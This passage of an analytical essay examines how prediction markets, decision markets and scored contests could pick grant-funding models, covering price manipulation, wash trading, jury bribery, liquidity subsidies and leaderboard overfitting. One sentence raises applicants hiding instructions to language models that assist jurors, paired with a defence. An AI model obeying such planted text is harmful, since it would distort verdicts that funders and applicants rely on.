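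The last condition is whether the true result becomes known. An election settles every bet on a known date, so anyone who corrects a price knows when they will be paid. The foundation's jury may never read the application. A trader who corrects its price faces the same small chance *q* of a jury reading as the applicant, but has no grant to gain.

Some defences work only against sudden attacks. The foundation could base its funding on the average price over a month instead of the closing price, so that a last-minute purchase would achieve little. A fall of 44 points lasting five minutes changes a 30-day average by about 0.005 of a point. But a push like those on Manifold, which still had about 3.5 of its 5 points left after 30 days, would change the average by at least about 3.5 points.

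Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, propose trade limits, which cap how far the price can change at a time. The manipulator they consider doesn't care about trading losses and does best by imitating a trader with very good news, so a cap limits how good that news can look. It wouldn't stop a manipulator from moving the price by 5 points, and it would slow down an honest trader who had found a serious mistake.

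### Faking volume

In wash trading, one person or a group acting together buys and sells the same tokens. One account gains what the other loses, so the trades cost nothing apart from fees. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Columbia University researchers that wash trades made up an average of 25% of trading volume over three years on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that traded almost entirely with one another, and their estimate peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024. They pointed to features of Polymarket's crypto-based structure that make wash trading possible, but didn't suggest that the company was responsible.

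Wash trading, in which a trader trades with itself, can mislead an official even if it doesn't change the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, prices in busier markets tended to recover more after being pushed, so an official might check volume before deciding whether to trust a price. An applicant could push its price up and then trade with itself until the market looked busy. Heavy trading can even be a sign of manipulation. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, periods with a manipulator averaged about 26 trades, compared with 16 in the others. Counting independent traders would be a better check, but it requires knowing who owns the accounts.

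Wash trades can also set the price on some exchanges. If an exchange matches buyers with sellers, and nobody else has an offer between 15p and 40p, two accounts with one owner can trade at 40p and make that the latest price. A foundation that based its funding on the latest trade price would be easy to fool. Open offers are harder to fake because a stranger may accept them. In the laboratory, attackers took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers, and the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still carried information when prices didn't. An automated market maker, which sets prices by formula, prevents this particular trick because buying tokens and selling them back returns the price to where it started.

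### Leaning on the jury

Bribing the jurors may be easier than manipulating the price. An applicant that pushes up the price expects to lose money on the tokens, but one that buys cheap tokens and then bribes the jurors to approve its project profits on the tokens and also wins the grant. Other traders won't correct the price, because they are paid for predicting the verdict, and any who learn of the bribe will buy too.

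A model's maker has more to gain from buying jury verdicts than any applicant does. In the decision market described earlier, traders forecast what share of each model's grants a jury would approve, and model A leads B by 71p to 66p. Suppose the jury will judge 50 of the adopted model's grants. B's forecast of 66% means 33 approvals, and if B's maker bought three more, B would have 36, or 72%. If traders expect that to happen, B's price rises to 72p and the foundation adopts B before any juror has voted.

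Random selection gives some protection against applicants, since each applicant's case has only a one in twenty chance of being read. The foundation can strengthen this protection by drawing the cases after trading closes. Hiding the jurors' names, as Yeung and colleagues propose, would make the jurors harder to bribe. Having a second juror read each case would help too, though it would halve the number of cases the jury could cover.

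GG24's open call for evaluations was more exposed to interested parties, because an Ethereum Name Service name doesn't show whether its owner holds tokens. Four friends who each wrote ten of the roughly 500 evaluations would supply about 8% of the total. The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme claims, but it does little about four people who each exaggerate by a factor of two, because honest jurors disagree by that much. The main safeguard was a three-person committee that vetted evaluations, and an interested party could lobby its members.

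Unclear rules add to the pressure, because both sides can claim that the verdict should go their way. On election night in 2000, the price of the Iowa exchange's token for a Bush win rose to nearly a dollar after television networks declared him the winner of the Electoral College. The token paid out on the popular vote, which he was losing. Traders corrected the price only the following day, even though the rule was written down and depended on a published count. A jury asked which project deserves more credit has no such count to cite when disappointed traders complain.

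### Changing the outcome

An interested party can also tamper with the facts being predicted, such as the donations behind the GG23 results. Suppose a market had run on how Gitcoin would divide that round's $1.5 million, with each project's token paying one cent for every percentage point of the pool the project received. A friend of one project buys 200,000 of its tokens at one cent each, then invents enough donors to raise the project's share from 1% to 2%. The fake donors would have brought the project another $15,000 even without the market, and the market adds a $2,000 profit on the tokens.

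A jury's verdict is harder to change from outside, and some attempts are useful, such as when a project improves its documentation to impress the jury. But if language models assist the jurors, as Buterin has suggested, an applicant could hide instructions to the models in its documents. Traders who hold NO tokens could also profit by hurting a project, for example by making a false complaint shortly before the jury meets. The foundation could give jurors a copy of each application saved before trading began, and check it for hidden text.

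### When a model's maker trades on its own model

The foundation can't simply ban makers from trading, because this kind of market depends on them to turn their models' forecasts into prices. Makers may also know more than anyone about how their models perform. But other traders can't tell whether a maker is buying because its model is good or because it wants the contract.

The refund rule in decision markets makes this worse, because a manipulator loses money on its trades only if the manipulation fails. Suppose B's maker sells tokens in A's market until the price falls from 71p to 65p. B now leads at 66p, so the foundation adopts B and cancels every trade on A. The maker wins the contract and gets its money back, so its only cost is having had its stake tied up. If other traders push A's price back above B's, the maker loses about 3p on each token it sold, assuming A was worth 71p.

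The same rule can also discourage traders who want to defend A. They can buy at 65p something worth 71p, but they earn nothing unless the buying lifts A's price above B's, so a trader who can't do that alone has little reason to start.

The foundation has a fairly simple remedy, because it can find out whom a model would fund without adopting that model. It can run all three models on the same 1,000 applications and have the jury read a random sample of each model's choices, so that every market settles whichever model wins. The samples would be small, but when models choose the same application, one reading can count for two or three of them.

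Subsidies can also remove the penalty for manipulation. A builder could spend Seer's trading credits on tokens for its own model, or for a project it works for, and lose none of its own money, so the cost of the attack in the formula at the start would be zero. Seer could forbid builders from using credits in markets where they have an interest, or require them to risk some of their own money there.

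Requiring disclosure would probably work better than banning interested parties from trading, since they could evade a ban through friends' accounts. If makers and applicants had to trade through registered accounts that everyone could see, other traders would know who wanted which price to rise. Conditions would then be closer to those of the 2006 laboratory experiment, where traders allowed for a bias they knew about. Limits on how much one person can hold would also make sense, but only if the operator checks identities. Otherwise a maker could open ten accounts, or trade in secret and leave the registered account idle.

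A scored contest has no market price for an interested party to manipulate. A model's maker can still bribe a juror, but money doesn't otherwise improve the model's score. For a funder that can't verify who is trading, this is a strong reason to prefer a contest.

Fear of manipulation can also do harm. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) tested how managers used prices when someone might be distorting them. When manipulators were in the market, managers made too little use of the information that prices still held. Suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated the market. If the foundation has promised to fall back on its usual process whenever it distrusts the market, a maker whose model is losing might therefore be able to get an accurate price thrown out with a few conspicuous trades, without having to buy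 the result.

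## Whether small markets carry enough information to choose

A price can be useless even when nobody is trying to distort it. If only two people have traded on an application, its price depends on what those two know and how much they staked. If nobody has traded, the price is still the operator's starting figure. So a funder needs to know how much money it takes to attract informed traders, and whether the resulting prices are the right basis for choosing.

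### What a subsidy buys

On many exchanges, a trade needs a buyer and a seller who agree on a price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the prediction markets with substantial trading volume work this way, but that the method works poorly when few people trade. Someone who knows that a price is wrong may find nobody to trade with. To solve this, Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula, with a sponsor covering its losses.

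His best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps count of the tokens it has sold on each outcome, *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and calculates

*C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of that expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move a price.

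Suppose *b* is $1,000 and a market with two outcomes opens at 0.50 each. A trader has to buy 1,386 YES tokens to push YES to 0.80. This raises *C* from 1,000 × ln 2 to 1,000 × ln 5, so the trader pays $916. If the true chance of YES is 0.50, the tokens are worth $693 on average and the trader expects to lose $223. If the true chance is 0.80, they are worth $1,109 and the trader expects to gain $193.

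These gains and losses follow a proper scoring rule. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader who changes the prices earns the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new prices and the old ones. A trader with no other interest in the result therefore does best, on any single trade, by moving the price to the probability they believe. Each trader starts from the prices the last one left, so the sponsor pays only for the overall improvement. If *n* outcomes open at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, which is $693 in this example, however many people trade.

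Choosing *b* is difficult. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes how tiny trades cause large price moves if *b* is too small, while prices barely move and the operator takes on a large subsidy if it is too large. The table shows both problems in a market that opens at 0.50.

| *b* | Sponsor's largest loss | Price after someone spends $916 on YES | Average reward for correcting 0.50 to 0.55 |
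|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | Above 0.999 | $0.50 |
| $1,000 | $693 | 0.80 | $5 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 0.54 | $50 |

The last column matters most for a grant market. The reward depends on how far the price was wrong, so correcting a small error pays very little. Suppose the foundation spends £5,000 subsidising its three markets on models A, B and C. If each opens at 50p, *b* can be about £2,400. A trader who discovers that A is worth 71p when it trades at 66p would expect to earn about £14 for correcting the price, but that discovery might determine which model is used to decide 950 applications. A contest could pay the whole £5,000 to the best entrant.

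Traders can profit from one another's mistakes as well as from the subsidy. An AI model can also collect hundreds of small payments at little extra cost, as Buterin assumes in his hopes for mini-markets. But its total earnings still have to cover the cost of building it.

### The money in Deep Funding's markets

In Deep Funding's trial, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions about 45 repositories. The operators supplied about $44,000 of liquidity and got about $38,000 back, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. They describe the loss of about $6,000, or $133 per repository, as the cost of the information, which assumes that trading moved prices closer to the jury's verdicts.

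The loss gives some support to the assumption. Under Hanson's formula, the sponsor loses money only if the closing prices score better than the opening ones. Deep Funding used a different formula, adapted from the crypto exchange Uniswap, but its market maker would also lose money to traders who moved prices in the right direction. The $6,000 loss doesn't show how much more accurate the prices became, or whether a few large corrections accounted for most of it.

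Trading in GG24 was much thinner. When the operators published a status report, model builders had traded about $1,500 in markets that were to divide $350,000, or one dollar for every $233 of grants. The operators asked Gitcoin for help attracting more trading. They do not seem to have published a final total.

The $1,500 also had to cover far more questions than the trial's money did. One entrant's account in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* lists 98 project weights, 98 originality scores and 3,677 dependency weights. Spread evenly, the trades would come to about 39 cents per question. Traders presumably concentrated on the larger projects, so most dependencies would have stayed at the prices an AI system had set.

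By a rough calculation, traders had little to gain from correcting prices. Suppose the 98 projects traded under Hanson's formula with *b* at $1,000, and one project that deserved 1% of the pool was trading at 2%. Its grant would be $7,000 instead of $3,500, but a trader who moved the price back to 1% would expect to earn only about $3. To make that correction worth about $300, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to $100,000. Its largest possible loss would then be $458,000, more than all the grants combined.

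The sponsor would lose that much only if the jury gave all the credit to a single project. If no final weight is more than double its opening price, the loss can't exceed *b* ln 2, or about $69,000. Good opening prices therefore make a market much cheaper to subsidise, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* gives lower losses for liquidity providers as one reason for using AI to set them. But good opening prices also leave less for traders to add, so the sponsor may be paying mostly to confirm the model that produced them.

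The early prices in GG24 were fairly flat. The two leading projects, Foundry and go-ethereum, had 3.3% and 3.1%, compared with about 1% each under an equal split. A contestant in the contest that followed started with nearly equal weights, and the score improved each time they concentrated the weights further, up to a version that gave Solidity about 37%. If the final verdicts are even roughly that concentrated, traders missed a large profit. The comparison is loose, though, because the prices may have moved after the status report and the contestant's best version still scored poorly.

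Another entrant, working on originality scores, blended market prices into the forecasts and got an error of 0.2191. Later versions, based on sorting projects into categories by hand, reduced the error to 0.1521. This suggests that the entrant could improve on whatever information the prices held, but it doesn't prove that the market was less accurate than a careful person, because the entrant submitted 22 versions and could tune each to the results of the last.

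### When the amount of liquidity shapes the grants

The operators also admit that the amount of liquidity has an "undue influence" on the weights, because prices don't change if there is too much and swing wildly if there is too little.

This happens because traders have limited money. With unlimited funds, a confident trader would push the price to their own estimate whatever the value of *b*. With $916, the same trader moves it to 0.80 in one market and to 0.54 in another. Two funders could therefore attract the same traders with the same beliefs but send different amounts to the same project because they set different values of *b*. Neither could justify the difference to an applicant, since the operator chose *b* before anyone had looked at the projects.

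The operators want to explore a version of Hanson's formula in which liquidity grows as people trade. Early trades would then move prices easily, and later ones would need more money to move them as much. That would be better than guessing the right amount of liquidity in advance. But someone would still have to choose how quickly liquidity grew, and a market with $1,500 in trades might never leave the early stage.

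An automated market maker quotes a price for every project, even those nobody has traded, so its prices can also hide how little anyone knows. Gitcoin's rules for the round let an evaluator's judgment override a market that looks manipulated or highly volatile, and too little liquidity would be expected to cause volatility. The rules make no similar exception for a price that has hardly moved. A funder could publish the opening price beside each current price, along with the number of independent traders who have changed it.

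### Why choosing by price can distort the price

More money would not fix every problem. Decision markets cancel the bets on the losing options, which helps a model's maker win a contract. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this rule can also give traders a reason to lie, even if they don't care which option wins.

Suppose the foundation will adopt model A or model B, and the jury will then read one grant chosen by the adopted model. Each model has a market that forecasts the chance that the jury will approve its grant. The true chance is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, but A's price is 0.8 and B's is 0.1. The market pays each trader the amount by which their change to a price reduces that price's Brier penalty.

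A trader who knows all this can profit from correcting B's price only if the foundation adopts B. If the trader honestly moves the price to 0.7, A still has the higher price, so the foundation adopts A and cancels the bets on B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves the price to 0.81 instead, the foundation adopts B, the worse model. The old price was wrong by 0.6 and the new one is wrong by 0.11, so the trader's expected gain is 0.6² − 0.11², or about 0.35.

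Other traders have little reason to undo this. Anyone who moves B back down to 0.7 causes the foundation to adopt A, which cancels their bet on B, so they earn nothing from the correction. Pushing A up to 0.82 would also restore the right choice, but the trader would expect a small loss because A is worth only 0.8.

A trader can also manipulate the decision by lowering the price of the option they don't want chosen. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70%, but can be paid for that knowledge only if the manager hires A. So the expert raises A to 70% and pushes B below 70%. The manager then hires A and cancels the bets on B, so the expert loses nothing on the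 false price.

Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the payouts on the chosen option by that chance. Suppose the foundation adopts the model with the higher price 95% of the time and the other model 5% of the time. If it adopts the lower-priced model, it multiplies payouts on that market by 20. The lower probability and the higher payout cancel out, so a trader's expected gain no longer depends on which model has the higher price.

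| What the trader does to B's price | Expected gain if the top price always wins | Expected gain under the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it at 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves it to 0.70, the honest figure | 0 | **0.36** |
| Moves it to 0.81 | **0.35** | 0.35 |

Chen and colleagues prove that no way of scoring traders can make honesty strictly the best policy unless every option has some chance of being chosen, so some such lottery is unavoidable. The proof covers only traders who consider one trade at a time and have no outside interest in the decision, so the remedy wouldn't stop B's maker from trying to win the contract.

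It is also expensive. In this example, the foundation's expected approval rate falls only from 80% to 79.5%, but under Hanson's formula with *b* at $1,000, the largest loss on the unlikely model's market would rise from $693 to about $13,900. If the foundation cut the chance of a random choice from 5% to 1%, that loss would rise to about $69,000. A wrong bet would also cost traders 20 times as much, so someone who wanted to move the unlikely model's price from 0.50 to 0.80 would have to put up about $18,300, which few people would do in a market like GG24's.

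An insurer could take on some of the risk, since the large payouts are rare and their average size doesn't change. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes such a scheme for the market's creator. Persuading anyone that the funder will go through with the lottery is harder. Chen and colleagues call doing so "simply not credible behavior", because a manager who knows which developer is faster will want to hire that one. If traders expect the funder to back out, they again have an incentive to lie.

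*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still says that using such markets for real decisions "appears to be a hard problem". There may be other ways around it. According to *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), Hudson (2025) showed that several forecasters can give a decision-maker usable predictions without a lottery if one forecaster's gain is another's loss.

A funder choosing between models can more easily solve this by having the jury sample every model's choices, as the previous section suggested. Traders can then be paid for what they know about B without having to make B win. Deep Funding's main market works in a similar way, because the jury's weights settle it whether or not a project gets the money. Betting on a jury's opinion has this advantage over betting on results, because nobody can observe what an unfunded project would have done with a grant.

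### What a conditional price measures

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) that a decision market could recommend the wrong option even if every trader were honest and every price accurate. The price of a bet that counts only if the funder adopts model C reflects what traders expect in situations where the funder adopts C. The funder wants to know what adopting C would cause, and the two can differ because correlation isn't causation.

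For example, suppose the foundation's trustees will follow the prices unless a newspaper reveals that many applications are fraudulent, in which case they will switch to model C, the most cautious. Such a scandal would also make the jury stricter with every model.

| | Chance | Approval rate with A | Approval rate with C | Model adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scandal | 80% | 70% | 75% | A |
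| Scandal | 20% | 45% | 50% | C |

C is five points better than A in both cases. But bets on C count only after a scandal, so C trades at 50p while A trades at 70p. Based on these prices, the foundation adopts A, the worse model. No trader can profit by correcting the prices, because each price is an accurate forecast of what will happen if the foundation adopts that model.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same argument in 2015, before Dynomight's post, using an imagined market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would lead to a nuclear attack. In its example, whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power affects both the election and the risk of an attack, so the price reflects his influence as well as hers. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* compares choosing by such prices to evidential decision theory, which favours the option one would most like to learn one had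 chosen.

Hanson accepts the point but doesn't think it matters much. He explained it in *Decision Selection Bias*, using the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. In his reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing when the decision will happen, or making some decisions at random.

The first two suggestions would often be enough. If the trustees announce that they will decide on 1 June according to that day's prices, everyone will know by then whether there has been a scandal. If there hasn't, C should trade at 75p and A at 70p. Letting insiders trade helps when the trustees know something the public doesn't, because their trades can reveal it before the decision. But a public body might find that hard to allow, since officials would be profiting from confidential information about their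 own decisions.

Suppose the foundation randomises by tossing a coin between A and C in 5% of cases and otherwise behaves as before. C's price rises only from 50p to about 52p, because most cases in which the foundation adopts C still involve a scandal. To get prices that measure cause and effect, the foundation would have to count bets only when the coin made the decision. C would then trade at 70p and A at 65p, which is the right order. But a bet on C would count only one time in 40, and the $5 reward for a five-point correction would shrink to about 13 cents unless the foundation multiplied the payouts.

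A funder can tolerate inaccurate prices if they rank the options correctly. Two crypto communities have tested whether small markets can do this for grants.

### Optimism's trial

Optimism runs a network that handles transactions for Ethereum, and its software underlies a family of networks it calls the Superchain. In spring 2025 it tested a version of futarchy. Forecasters and its usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project was to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The grants were meant to increase the value of assets deposited in these projects on the Superchain. Forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received the grant.

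The market had plenty of participants. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, an average of 268 per project, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. But the forecasters used play money, and nearly 89% of them had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

| Project | Forecasters' rank | Forecast growth | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
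| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59m | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48m | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47m | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44m | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2m | Outside the top ten |
| Silo | 6 | $41.2m | 8 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7m | 1 |

The forecasts were far too high, totaling $239 million in growth for the five winners, which actually grew by about $31 million according to one reply to the findings. Rocket Pool, the forecasters' first choice, stayed at zero. Optimism thinks people confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with use of the token it issues, although the forecasting site displayed the definition. The Grants Council ranked Rocket Pool second, so it may have made the same mistake. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* warns that conditional markets are only as good as their criteria, and here a poorly understood criterion wasted one of the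 five grants.

Optimism suggests that the figures were inflated because participants using play money had nothing to lose and projects had a reason to raise their own forecasts. It also suggests that the initial supply of 50 million play tokens may have anchored the predictions. The narrow range of forecasts fits that explanation: from second place to tenth, they ran only from $48 million to $37.4 million, although the projects differed widely in size. One participant in Optimism's discussion complained that forecasters expected some projects with about $1 million in deposits to grow fourfold within weeks.

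Optimism's prizes for forecasters probably made the market prices less informative. Its *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) says that percentage profit counted for 75% of a forecaster's result and the amount of profit for 25%. Someone with a small balance of free tokens could therefore do well by gambling on an extreme outcome, similar to how contestants take long shots when only the top places win.

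The forecasters' choice of projects looks better than their forecasts. Deposits in their five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's original top five. Two projects were on both lists, so the difference comes from the other three on each. Most of it comes from one of the forecasters' picks, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of fifth place. The forecasters also chose the worst performer on either list.

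That is too little evidence to show that the market was better. A random draw of five of the 22 projects would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time. A participant in the council's selection suggested random choice as a fairer comparison. The participant said that members had received little more than "names on a spreadsheet" and had left some voting slots blank. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to run its usual process, which normally produces much fuller applications.

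The price difference between winning and losing was also very small. Polynomial won a grant in fifth place with a price of 0.41237, while Silo missed out in sixth with 0.41201. If those prices convert to dollars as the published forecasts suggest, the gap represents about $36,000 of predicted growth. The forecasts for the winners were too high by more than $40 million each on average, which is about a thousand times that gap.

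Optimism used the near-tie to test whether the grants had any effect, comparing projects just above and below the cut-off. In its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, winning a grant at first appears to increase deposits. Once the analysis adjusts for each project's earlier growth, the estimated effect is still positive but no longer statistically significant. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

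That result points to a weakness in the question forecasters were asked. They had to predict a project's total growth with a grant, so a project that would have grown just as much without one could still rank first. To find out where a grant would do the most good, the funder would also need a market price for each project's growth without the grant, and would then choose the projects with the largest gap between the two prices. This would double the number of markets to 44, and a small error in either price could exceed the difference between them.

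### Filecoin's markets

Filecoin, a network for storing data, ran markets alongside the second round of a scheme that rewards people for useful work they have already done. Traders predicted which projects would finish in the top or bottom 10% by funding. They were forecasting the result of a separate process, so their prices didn't determine any grants.

*Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that prices pointed clearly to an outcome for only four projects in the top 10% category, correctly for two and incorrectly for two. About three times as many people traded on the top projects as on the bottom ones, perhaps because well-known projects are easier to identify than the weakest among many obscure ones. This would be a problem for a funder with a fixed number of grants, which needs accurate prices near the cut-off, where projects are neither famous nor obviously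 bad.

More worryingly, many prices didn't change even after Filecoin announced the results. Anyone could have read the announcement and made a guaranteed profit in play money. If traders didn't act on results that were already public, they were unlikely to spend hours researching a project whose result was still unknown.

The rewards gave traders little reason to pursue larger profits, because the organisers split 200 FIL, Filecoin's token, equally among five traders. Clément Lesaege, who also helped design Deep Funding's market, made the most profit in both categories, with a total of more than 4,200 units of play money. Another of the five made 75 units and received the same 40 FIL.

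A funder could test for this failure while its market is still open by publishing the jury's verdict on a few applications and watching how quickly their prices move to match. If the prices didn't move, the funder would know that too few people were paying attention for the other prices to carry much information, and it could fall back on a scored contest before awarding any grants.

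## Whether the top of a leaderboard is the best model

A scored contest produces a ranking even if nobody trades, and the foundation would adopt the model at the top. That model may have won by luck, because each score is based on a small number of verdicts. Its builder may also have overfitted it to the verdicts used for the public leaderboard. Scoring models on held-out data guards against overfitting, but a model could still win by luck.

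### Luck

Suppose 30 builders enter equally good models, each of which would agree with the jury on 60% of all applications, and the jury checks 200. The standard deviation of one model's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 67%, which is 7 points above its true rate of agreement.

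Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. It occurs even if every score is an unbiased estimate, because picking the highest score favours models whose errors happened to raise their scores. If the models really are equal, the foundation loses nothing by picking the winner over its rivals, but believing the winner's score does harm. For example, if the foundation's baseline is known to agree with the jury 63% of the time, the winner appears to be 4 points better than the baseline but is actually 3 points worse.

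If the models differ, the foundation also risks picking the wrong one. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. Some of their results made the overstatement look too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The table applies the corrected figures to models A, B and C, each scored on 50 verdicts. At about 60% accuracy, each score has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

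| True gap between each model and the next | Chance that the best model comes first | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 42% | 5.8 points |
| 2.8 points | 50% | 5.4 points |
| 6.9 points | 73% | 3.7 points |
| 13.9 points | 92% | 1.5 points |

With gaps of 1.4 points between models, the contest picks the best model only slightly more often than choosing at random, which would pick it a third of the time. The gaps have to be about 12.5 points for the contest to pick the best model nine times in ten.

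Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each score towards the score one would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose experience suggests that models' true accuracy varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 200 checks per model, chance adds a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a little over half of the variance in scores is due to luck. A winning score of 67% should then be lowered to about 63%. If every model faced the same cases, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, but it may change whether the foundation decides to use a model at all.

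### How many verdicts a ranking needs

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard formula for the number of checks needed. If *k* entries are fixed before anyone sees the *n* verdicts, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε to

2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*)

For 30 models, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this gives

*n* = ln(2 × 30 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,418

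The number of checks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of models. One model would need 738 checks and 300 models would need 1,879. Halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 roughly quadruples the number of checks for 30 models, to about 5,700. Even with a margin of 5 points, the winner could be almost 10 points worse than the best model, if the winner's score was about 5 points too high and the best model's was about 5 points too low.

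The bound is conservative because it holds for any level of model accuracy. For models that are right about 60% of the time, a normal approximation reduces the figure to about 950. With the foundation's 50 verdicts, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 22 points for three models.

These figures hold no matter how the models' errors are related. In practice, models tend to fail on the same cases, so a hard batch of applications lowers all their scores together. This makes the ranking more reliable than each model's separate margin of error suggests.

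In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck raised the top score on 14 benchmarks for language models. They repeatedly drew a random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on that set, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the results to the benchmark's full size, they estimated that top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. They also grouped models whose plausible ranks overlapped.

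| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

The top score on SWE-bench Verified is an estimated 0.9 points too high. The estimate would be about 5 points if all 173 systems were equally good and made independent errors, but many are clearly weaker and the systems' errors overlap. Seven of the 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points, so some of those new leaders may not have been better than the systems they replaced.

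The two benchmarks with 50 tasks are most like the foundation's situation, and they have the largest corrections. A fairly small test can still produce a clear winner if one model is far enough ahead, as happened on Tau2 Telecom.

To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They calculate that a benchmark would need about four times as many tasks to halve the overstatement.

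### Repeated feedback

The figure of 1,418 holds only if builders finish their models before they see any scores. On a public leaderboard, builders see a score after each entry and can use it to design the next. If the entries are fixed in advance, the largest error among the scores is of order √(log *k* / *n*), which grows very slowly as entries are added. If entries depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*).

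Blum and Hardt use a deliberate attack to show that an entrant can beat chance on a leaderboard without learning anything about the applications. The entrant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and then submits a final list with the majority answer of the kept lists on each case. With *n* cases, each kept list agrees with the hidden verdicts more often than chance by an amount of order 1/√*n*. Adding up *k* kept lists multiplies that advantage by *k* but the random noise by only √*k*, so the majority vote beats chance by roughly √(*k* / *n*).

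The table gives approximate scores on a leaderboard of 200 verdicts. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 59% |
| 200 | 60% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 90% |

The attack works even if the entrant doesn't know which cases the leaderboard uses. Blum and Hardt tested it on 12,000 cases, 4,000 of which counted for the public score. The final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

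An honest builder who keeps every change that raises the score does a milder version of this by accident. Held-out data protects the final ranking, but the public leaderboard will still mislead anyone who relies on it during the contest, including builders choosing their final submission.

### Leaderboards that release less

A leaderboard can reduce the problem by giving builders less information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method called Thresholdout, which uses a training set that builders can see and a hidden set that they can't. When a builder asks for a score, the program compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, such as 4 points, the builder gets the training score and learns only that the hidden score is close to it. If they differ by more,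 the builder gets the hidden score with random noise added. After giving out a set number of these noisy scores, the program stops returning scores altogether.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 random variables and unrelated labels, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. An analyst picked the 500 variables that looked most useful on both the training set and an ordinary hidden set, each with 10,000 cases. The resulting model appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both. When Thresholdout controlled access to the hidden set, the reported score stayed close to the model's true accuracy. In a second test, where 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good model with Thresholdout.

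Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of those questions expose overfitting. But the settings in the proof require nearly 5 million hidden cases to keep 30 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend anyone to use those settings directly, and looser ones worked in their tests.

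Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and suits a contest better. Builders see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin; otherwise they see the previous best again. A random change that helps slightly therefore looks the same as one that does harm, so the attack above gets much less information from each score.

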